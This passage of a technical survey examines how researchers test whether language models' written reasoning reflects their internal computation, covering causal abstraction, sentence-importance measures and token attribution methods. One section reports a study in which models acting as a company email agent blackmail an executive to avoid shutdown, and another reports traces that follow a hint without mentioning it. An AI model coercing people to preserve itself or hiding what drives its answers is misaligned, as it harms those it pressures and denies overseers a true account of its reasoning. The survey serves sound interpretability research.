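An IIA of 65% could mean that Llama has no carry variable. It could also mean that Llama has one but doesn't store it along straight directions, in which case no rotation can isolate it. Non-linear maps would then be the obvious remedy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*. Only one team entered the part on locating variables, and it made substantial gains with such maps.

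Such gains may mean very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes a few mild conditions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that every possible output can be produced by some activation in each layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

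The rough reason is that a swap combines part of one activation with part of another, usually in a way that no ordinary input would produce. An unrestricted map can send each such combination to whatever activation yields the output the description predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce the outputs.

The paper's experiments go further than the theorem, because they match an algorithm to networks that can't do the task. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model continues with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the IIA reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. In another experiment, rotations located the variables of a small network in its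 early layers but did much worse in the third, which suggested that the network held them in the early layers. With non-linear maps this difference disappeared, and the variables appeared to be in every layer.

Finding a computation that matches a written step does not confirm the step if a researcher could also match a different step to the same network. For example, if a researcher can fit both "carried the 1" and "estimated the size and worked out the last digit" to any network that adds, a good fit is not evidence for either description.

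### Restricting the map and demanding generalization

One reply is to allow only linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction but would first have to decode information stored in a more complicated way. The experiments with names give this restriction some support. For the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout. But the restriction assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and researchers have trained small networks that don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. This is weak evidence that such models always store these variables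 linearly, because most of the search has used linear tools.

Researchers using linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) went back to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B with a map only slightly freer than a rotation, since it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. With this map, the swaps worked, which researchers would usually take to mean that they had found the carry. But when the team checked how each point in the two dimensions affected the output, they saw two unrelated directions at right angles. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten, whatever the input. The map had joined them, so that a difference along the first direction produced a shift along the second.

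Several checks support this reading. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although the model may have compensated for the loss. The researchers could also connect the same carry direction to changes of amounts other than ten, even though such changes are not carries. The same method worked for a rule that no competent model follows, that a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can connect any two such directions if the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

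The carry direction probably exists because a model that represents the rough size and last digit of a sum has enough information to determine whether there was a carry. A probe could read the carry from such a model even if the model never used it. Researchers can test for this by checking where the activations for ordinary inputs lie. For a rule that the model follows, such as "key is" and "keys are", the activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces "is", and those for plural subjects in the region that produces "are". The activations for sums with and without a carry were also clearly separate, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same.

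Another reply is to require that a match hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that the map for the names task failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind isn't enough, because both the flexible maps and the false carry passed such tests. The new inputs have to differ in ways that shouldn't matter if the description is true.

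Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the theorem on this requirement. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behavior. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If she uses a general procedure for judging sameness, she should also be able to do this with arrows. An explanation is useful if it predicts such cases, and a map that relies on accidents of the training examples won't predict them. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

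Requiring generalization is the stronger of the two replies because it doesn't depend on knowing how models store information. It also distinguishes the two claims about 36 + 59. The feature for "6 plus 9" also worked in a journal citation, where no sum was written with a plus sign, and it fired in astronomical tables and lists of costs. Tests of the false carry in Llama have so far succeeded only on plain two-digit sums. But a false variable could still pass on new inputs if its two directions happened to exist everywhere, so researchers also need to check what happens when they delete it.

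### Written steps as state

The discussion so far assumes that a written step is a description, whether true or false, but Levy and colleagues reject that assumption. They compare a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helps in the next interval, perhaps in a private code, and would have no reason to record how they arrived at it.

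On this view, the trace is the state of a computation, like the contents of a computer's memory between two instructions. A state is there for the next step to use, and many different computations could have produced it. In the paper's example, a program that generates the Catalan numbers might compute two terms at a time and write down only every second one. It would write 1, 5 and 42, and recompute the missing terms whenever it needed them.

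Matching words to computation would then mean decoding the text. Researchers would have to find out what information the model takes from each token and how it uses that information, without assuming that the English meaning is a guide. Interchange interventions suit this task well when applied to tokens instead of activations. For example, the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number writes 1, 1, 2, 5 as 11, 11, 12, 15. The next term is normally 1·5 + 1·2 + 2·1 + 5·1 = 14, which the program writes as 24. A researcher who suspects this code can test it by changing the 15 to 17. If 17 stands for 7, the next term becomes 7 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 18, and the program should write 28.

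Whether real traces describe the computation that produced them is still unsettled. The experiments that Levy and colleagues cite show traces that omit or misstate causes in some cases, which is not enough to support their unqualified claim that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. They also suggest a reason why the English meaning might often be the right one. Models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, in which "so the subtotal is 120" usually precedes sentences that treat the subtotal as 120, and using the words as a private code would go against that training.

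A sentence can also be part of the computation it describes. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, the 1 becomes part of the input for every later token, and the model can use it. A researcher could test whether the model uses the 1 by changing the sentence to "carry the 0". If the model then answered 85 instead of 95, the written carry would be a step in the computation that runs through the text, even though the model probably reaches 95 without a carry when it answers in one word.

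## Which written steps change the answer

Changing "carry the 1" to "carry the 0" tests whether a model uses that sentence. To find which sentences in a whole trace matter, researchers compare the outcomes with and without each sentence. They can create the version without it in several ways, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the sentence matters.

Suppose a model has to say how fast a train moved if it covered 180 km in 2 hours, including a 30-minute stop. It writes, "I should subtract the stop first. That leaves 1.5 hours. So the speed was 120 km/h." Here are four tests of the second sentence:

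| Test of "That leaves 1.5 hours" | Likely result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer at once, just before and just after the sentence | 90 before, 120 after | important |
| Let the model continue freely, from just before and just after | 120 both times, because the plan already leads to 1.5 | unimportant |
| Delete the sentence and keep the rest | 120, copied from the third sentence | unimportant |
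| Change 1.5 to 1.25, cut off the rest, and make the model answer | 144 | important |

All four verdicts can be right. The model can't get any further without the number 1.5, but it would have written that number anyway, and once it has written the third sentence, it can continue without the second.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Bogdan and colleagues ran the first two tests on the 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. At every sentence they sampled 100 continuations, or rollouts. They analyzed only the sentences before the model settled on an answer, the point after which more than 98% of rollouts agreed. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, and planning and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) made up about 15% each.

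For forced-answer importance, they cut the trace after a sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" with an open answer box, and recorded the answers. If $F_i$ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence $i$, the sentence's importance is the difference between the distributions on either side of it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[F_{i-1} \,\|\, F_i\right], \qquad \text{where } D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

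This Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the answers 19 and 20 have shares of 30% and 70% before a sentence and 90% and 10% after it, the divergence is $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.03$.

Forced answers undervalue plans. Right after "I'll convert this to decimal", the model has converted nothing, so its forced answer is no better than before. Counterfactual importance avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning. One set of rollouts keeps sentence $S_i$ and ends in an answer $A_{S_i}$. The other starts just before it, so the model writes some replacement $T_i$ and ends in an answer $A'_{S_i}$. Often the replacement says the same thing in other words, which would make any sentence look unimportant. The researchers therefore count only replacements with a different meaning ($T_i \not\approx S_i$):

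$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

They used a small network to turn sentences into vectors, and counted two sentences as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8, the median in their data.

Calculations ranked highest when measured by forced answers, but planning and uncertainty ranked above calculations and recalled facts when measured by counterfactual importance. This second ranking also held in another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two rankings are compatible because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that moment, while a plan determines which calculations it will do. But the second ranking is least reliable for calculations the model nearly always writes, which matter most for the comparison, because few rollouts pass the filter. The paper acknowledges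 that estimates from fewer than about ten of these rollouts are noisy.

KL divergence also has no direction. A sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another gets a high score even if the chance of a right answer stays the same. For this reason Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance as advantage, a concept from reinforcement learning:

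$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the chance of reaching a given answer from the text so far, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the chance after adding step $a_t$. Their difference, the advantage, applies to a whole step the difference $p_t - p_{t-1}$ that other researchers use for single tokens. A step that the model was certain to write has an advantage of zero, even if the answer logically depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression, which requires working out each of its parts. If the model reaches the answer from any point in the trace, the steps that work out those parts have no advantage.

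Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the chance by more than 0.1. In one set of traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential. With the mode on, the share was lower, and calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the types of step that were most often consequential in correct traces. Both papers therefore support the finding that uncertainty matters, but the low rank of calculations may be specific to the models or the measure that Bogdan and colleagues used.

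### Looking at attention instead

Resampling treats the network as a black box, but Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. They averaged the attention weights between sentences and found that some heads spread their attention evenly, while others, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Heads' scores for this concentration were fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention from receiver heads.

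Deleting receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy, but only when the researchers deleted very many. Deleting 512 of the 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, compared with 37% when they deleted as many other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads deleted, the figures were 49% and 53%, too close to tell apart, and deleting 128 made no clear difference. Receiver heads are therefore somewhat more important than others, but the model doesn't depend on any small group of them.

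The third method, attention suppression, blocks attention to a sentence, because high attention alone doesn't prove influence. It hides the sentence from every later token, in all layers and heads, while leaving the later text unchanged. The researchers then measure how much the predicted probabilities change at each later token and average the changes within each sentence. This captures only direct effects. If sentence 5 affects sentence 30 through a result written in sentence 12, suppressing sentence 5 leaves that result in place, whereas resampling from sentence 5 may remove it. Suppression also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

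The three methods agree only weakly. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more effect on later sentences in the resampling test, but the rank correlation was 0.22. The effects measured by suppression and resampling correlated at 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure different kinds of influence. Both points are fair, but a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. This supports a general tendency but is far too weak to justify substituting one method for another on a particular sentence.

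### 66666 in base 16

One trace shows what the methods can do together. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward an answer of 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, not 0110.

The share of rollouts with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forced answers miss this turn, since sentence 13 only begins the conversion. The model went on to calculate

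$$6 \cdot (16^4 + 16^3 + 16^2 + 16 + 1) = 419{,}430, \qquad \lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19$$

The model noticed in sentences 42 to 45 that its new result conflicted with its first answer of 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Suppression linked the decision in sentence 12 to recheck the first answer to the discovery of the conflict in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66. Receiver heads focused on the sentences where each new calculation began.

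The written explanation that leading zeros don't count justified the model's correction but did not cause it, though someone reading the finished trace might think it did. The model wrote this explanation 53 sentences after the turn that led to the right answer, and it had already calculated 19 by then.

### Corrupting a step

Resampling takes thousands of rollouts per trace. Putting an error into a step takes far fewer runs. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, change one step, for instance from "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", delete everything after it, and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer shrinks. The preference is the gap between the score $\ell$ of the right answer's first token and that of the best wrong one, divided by the typical spread $S$ of the model's scores:

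$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is 75 if the gap falls from 4 to 1, 100 if it falls to zero, and negative if it grows. Dividing by the clean gap makes different models comparable. The paper attributes this to $S$, but $S$ divides both gaps and cancels out.

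On school arithmetic, NLDD averaged about 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. All three models solved at least 99% of logic puzzles with invented rules, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", but NLDD on these puzzles was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma's negative score means that it favored the right answer more strongly after a corrupted, shortened chain than after its full one.

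The corrupted chain contains a false statement and also lacks all the later steps. A high score may therefore reflect either the error or the missing steps, and a low score may mean that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, after which steps contribute little, but their own results fit this poorly. The most influential step lay anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through the chain, and on the logic puzzles it was the last step for two of the three models.

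### Removing one sentence at a time

Deletion is simpler still, and it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending them prompts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, gave 16 models the question again together with their own reasoning minus one sentence. If the full reasoning of $n$ sentences gives answer $y$, and the reasoning without sentence $i$ gives $y_{-i}$, then

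$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,y_{-i} \neq y\,\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. They also gave each model the question with only one of the sentences. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that were enough to bring back the original answer. Some of the results:

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | film reviews, positive or negative | 0.1% | 98.2% |
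| DeepSeek-V3.2 | school arithmetic | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | school arithmetic | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | film reviews, positive or negative | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | school arithmetic | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative, and that reinforcement learning makes models such as OpenAI's o4-mini depend on every step. The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. In the sufficiency test, the model could still read the film review and had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have recovered the original answer about half the time. o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time, which suggests that the software often failed to get a readable answer. Each failure counts as a changed answer and raises the necessity score.

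This had already happened once in the same study. The program that extracted answers misread Claude Opus's replies on the task of sorting news by topic, which gave an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After a correction, accuracy was 86% and necessity 3.5%. The published results still show a suspicious mix of low accuracy (36%) and high necessity (76%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro on that task, which the paper attributes to the model reaching wrong conclusions.

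The low figures are more trustworthy, because failures of this kind raise measured necessity. Deleting one sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning about a film review almost never changes the model's verdict, but that doesn't mean the reasoning has no effect on it.

### Why removal understates importance

Suppose a trace works out 120 km/h twice, by different routes, and the model answers correctly if either derivation is intact. Deleting any one sentence leaves one whole derivation, so every sentence has a necessity of zero, even though deleting both derivations would change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty respond to this objection by arguing that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would take an implausible 1,000 routes, but they base that number on $1/k$, which is only the maximum necessity with $k$ independent routes. Two complete routes are enough to bring it down to zero, as in the example. The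 model can often also get the answer from the question itself, for instance by rereading the film review. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55 percentage points more of the arithmetic problems with written reasoning than without, yet removing one sentence seldom changed the answer.

Long traces contain a lot of repetition. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cut steps from the end of correct traces by four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, then had the models answer immediately. In all eight combinations of model and problem set, the models could still answer correctly with more than 60% of the steps removed.

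One remedy is to test a step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with them altered. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) change the numbers in a step, make the model answer right after it, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. This effect, $E_{\text{intact}}$, is their measure of the step's necessity. They then repeat the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, to get $E_{\text{damaged}}$.

 

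The True-Thinking Score averages the size of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{damaged}}|\right)$$

Suppose either of two steps is enough to reach the answer. Altering the later step has no effect if the earlier one is intact and a full effect if the earlier one is damaged, so the later step scores 0.5. The earlier step scores 1 because the model has to answer before it reaches the later one. Deleting one step at a time from the finished trace would have given both steps a score of zero. Even with this correction, most steps score very low. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces all at once, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Deleting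 steps together gives better evidence that many are dispensable than deleting them one at a time. But the score relies on forced answers, so it is probably too low for plans, for the same reason as before.

A model that is free to continue can also write the missing content again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep resampling until a sentence's content stays out of the trace, and call the number of attempts its resilience. They then compute importance only from rollouts in which nothing similar to $S_i$ appears at any later position $j$:

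$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models blackmail him. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally influential. Under the stricter measure, plans had more influence than other sentences, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence" disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect. The result for plans, unlike the one for self-preservation, follows partly from the definition, because a trace that never mentions anything like a threat to expose the affair is unlikely to end in blackmail.

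In the same paper, sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail when the researchers wrote them by hand or took them from other traces. Models often ignored or overrode these inserted sentences. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Tests that corrupt a step may therefore understate how much a model relies on its own words.

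An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that no single one scores high. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and collected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed progressively longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The share of rollouts that chose the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at a particular sentence. The word "Wait" was also 30% rarer in hinted traces, so part of the hint's effect was that the model left doubts unwritten, and tests of the written sentences can't measure that part.

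### Predicting importance from text and from activations

An overseer can't run 100 rollouts for every sentence a model writes, so they would like to recognize the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues show how hard this is. In one trace, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change, but the second time it found a sign error and the chance rose from 52% to 94%.

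Language models were asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Training helped, but mainly on traces with wrong answers. On those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. On traces with right answers, the figure was 8% to 16%, and the maximum possible was 72%.

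Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, had more success with activations. For each correct trace, they looked for a small set of steps that still led the model to the right answer at least four times out of five and still read like something the model might have written. They counted the steps in this set as important and the rest as removable. They averaged the activations over each step's tokens, joined the averages from all layers, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of step apart. Across five reasoning models, the probe was right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the same text, was right at most 60% of the time.

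Activations never depend on later text, so the probe identifies which steps the rest of the solution will need, before the model has written it.

The comparison with Gemini favored the probe, which was trained on thousands of labeled steps, while Gemini got only instructions. The researchers also left out steps of middling importance, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Because they had used the models' internal gradients to produce the labels, they repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. The probe also beat text classifiers trained on the same labels as the probe, but by a smaller margin than it beat Gemini.

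They also found that a probe was just as accurate on the activations of a different model that had only read the trace. Since that model had only the text, the information about which steps are removable must be in the question and the trace. It is easy to extract from the activations, but a prompted reader misses it. Advantage is probably harder to predict from a trace because it depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and the trace contains only what it did write.

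### What happens inside an important step

Each of these tests intervenes on a whole sentence at once, by replacing its words, deleting them, or hiding all of their activations. The tests can therefore show that something in the sentence affected the answer, but not which of its roughly 1,400 vectors were responsible.

A step with a low importance score can still contain a computation that decides the answer. Similarly, a subtotal that the model is certain to write can decide the answer without being a fork. A low score means that the model would have reached the same result anyway. It doesn't guarantee that the computation behind the step is harmless or that the words describe it correctly.

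Resampling can identify an important step, but it doesn't show why the model took it. Switching to decimal at sentence 13 made a correct answer much more likely. The model may already have represented the fact that the leading zero doesn't count, which it wrote 53 sentences later, or it may have started a second method as a routine check. Both possibilities would produce the same sentence and the same jump in accuracy. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the activations at the end of sentence 12, where the model selected the first word of sentence 13.

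## Building step-to-step scores from token-level scores

Many attribution methods score pairs of tokens by estimating how much an earlier token contributed to a later one that the model wrote, for example by masking the earlier token and measuring how much less probable the later one becomes. A trace of 4,208 tokens, the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, contains almost nine million such pairs but only about 10,300 pairs of sentences. To find out which sentence led to which, researchers have to combine the token scores into sentence scores, and how they combine them can change which sentence ranks highest.

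### Averaging a block

The token scores form a matrix with a row for each generated token and a column for each token before it. Walker and Ewetz split the text at line breaks and sentence ends, assign each token to its sentence, and average the block of scores where two sentences meet. If $a_{ij}$ is the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$, and $|I|$ and $|J|$ are the numbers of tokens in two sentences, the contribution of sentence $J$ to sentence $I$ is

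$$A_{IJ} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|J|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}$$

Suppose a trace about the train contains "leaves 1.5 hours", then "now divide", and then "speed is 120", with one token per word and these scores:

| | leaves | 1.5 | hours | now | divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The link from 1.5 to 120 is by far the strongest in the matrix. But the first block averages 0.90/9 = 0.10 and the second averages 0.12, so averaging makes "now divide" look like the more important sentence. If each sentence had a more realistic 29 tokens, the block would have 841 entries and the same link would add only about 0.001 to the average.

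The sum and the maximum both recover the link here, but they have faults of their own. Adding a third earlier sentence, with ten tokens that each contribute 0.04 to every later token, makes each method pick a different winner:

| Earlier sentence | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves 1.5 hours | 0.10 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| now divide | **0.12** | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| the ten-token sentence | 0.04 | **1.20** | 0.04 |

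The sum favors long sentences. The maximum has the same weakness as in pooling, since one spurious link from a comma could rank a sentence first. Wang and colleagues, who cut traces at openings such as "Wait", compromise by dividing the sum by the square root of the number of tokens in the earlier segment. In the example this gives 0.52, 0.51 and 0.38, so the right sentence narrowly ranks first. They found that the plain sum worked about as well for their purposes.

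Researchers can avoid combining token scores by masking whole sentences, as Walker and Ewetz do with their masking methods. Methods based on gradients or attention still produce token scores, which researchers then have to combine.

### Credit that stops inside the trace

Researchers often want to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer. The simplest approach is to attribute the answer's tokens to all earlier tokens and keep only the prompt's scores. This works badly when the model reasons at length, because the answer depends mostly on the last few reasoning steps. The prompt's mention of a 30-minute stop affects the answer through "That leaves 1.5 hours", so almost all the credit goes to that sentence instead of the stop.

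*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a single example, in which Qwen3 8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text. With longer reasoning, the trace's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the share of the relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%, no better than a random ranking. The scores are valid estimates of direct influence, since the trace is the answer's immediate source, but they don't show where the trace got its information.

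Walker and Ewetz's method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), passes the credit on. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each row of the matrix $A$ so that it adds up to one. It then multiplies the scores along each path and adds up all the paths:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because tokens can only depend on earlier ones.

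Suppose the answer gets 0.8 of its credit directly from the step "That leaves 1.5 hours", 0.2 from the prompt's "180 km in 2 hours", and none from the stop. The 1.5-hours step gets 0.7 of its own credit from the stop and 0.3 from "180 km in 2 hours". Chaining raises the stop's score from 0 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the score for "180 km in 2 hours" from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Walker and Ewetz tested this with five attribution methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Chaining improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. However, the inserted sentences were very easy to recognize, and it might be correct to give a sentence with the crucial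 number more than an equal share.

In their other tests, they deleted the prompt's sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how probable the model's original output still was after each deletion. The average of these probabilities, called RISE, is low if the ranking puts the most important sentences first. A variant called MAS adds a penalty if the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops in probability. Chaining did better in all 120 comparisons on these two measures, with average gains of 11% on the two fact-retrieval tasks and 16% on arithmetic.

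Because every path ends in the prompt, the rescaling always gives the prompt all of the credit, even if a step came from a fact the model learned in training or from the chance choice of a token. These tests don't measure that problem. Removing negative scores also hides any step that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz remove them because negative scores keep changing sign when chained and can cancel out real influences.

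### Attributing a whole span at once

Chaining at the level of tokens is slow because most methods have to run once for every token they explain. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, handles a whole span in one run. An attention head adds $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight and the vector $v_j$ depends only on the earlier token $j$. The contribution of token $j$ to a span $S$ is therefore

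$$Z = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three tokens in the span attend to token $j$ with weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the software computes $v_j$ once and multiplies it by 0.7. It compares the result with $Y$, the sum of the span's own vectors:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, so the score is the amount by which $Y$ would shrink without $Z$. If $Y = (4, -2)$ and $Z = (3, 0)$, the score is 6 − 3 = 3. If $Z = (-3, 0)$, removing it would make $Y$ larger, so the score is zero. Contributions to different tokens can also cancel in the sum. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no harm from it in their tests.

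To pass credit through the trace, FlashTrace first attributes the answer to everything before it. It then attributes the trace, weighting each trace token by the credit it has just received. If the trace got a share $\rho_0$ of the credit, the prompt's final scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores from the two runs. More runs are possible, but the main experiments use only this one extra run, or hop. Credit that the second run assigns to earlier parts of the trace is lost, whereas CAGE follows it all the way back.

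FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a span of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest competitor took over 38 minutes. Its accuracy depended on the task. When Qwen3 8B had to follow a chain of ten variable assignments, FlashTrace placed 51% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 17% for the next best method. When the model had to retrieve eight separate facts, FlashTrace placed only 7.5% there, which is less than chance, and no other method did noticeably better.

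The paper's ablation gives little evidence that the extra hop improves the scores. On questions that combine several facts, RISE was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it, and MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Even without the extra hop, FlashTrace did better than the older method IFR, which had a RISE of 0.146. The hop may make little difference to the scores because the deletion test measures the probability of the trace and the answer together. The trace is much longer than the answer, so the test mostly measures whether a method finds what the trace depends on, and is a weak check of whether it assigns credit for the answer correctly.

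Pan and colleagues also tried explaining only the last token of the output, which reduced the share of relevant tokens found from 38% to 16% on another set of such questions. They report that FlashTrace itself fails when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, or when formatting or connecting words receive too much credit. In those cases they recommend treating its output as a rough indication of where to look.

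Other methods vary the same ideas. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and traces the flow toward the answer to decide which tokens to reinforce in training. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the scores, so a token can count against a response. It found more of the facts hidden in long texts than FlashTrace did, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

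### Gradients over segments

Wang and colleagues attribute the answer to the trace with integrated gradients. This method starts with a blank padding token's embedding at every position and moves to the real embeddings in small steps, here 50. At each step it measures how strongly the prediction of the right answer, $F$, responds to each entry of a token's embedding. With $x$ for the real embedding, $x'$ for the blank one and $m$ for the number of steps, a token's score is

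$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_k (x_k - x'_k)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{j}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_k}$$

A segment $S$ of $N$ tokens then gets two scores:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} |\mathrm{IG}_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_{n \in S} \mathrm{IG}_n\right|}{\sum_{n \in S} |\mathrm{IG}_n|}$$

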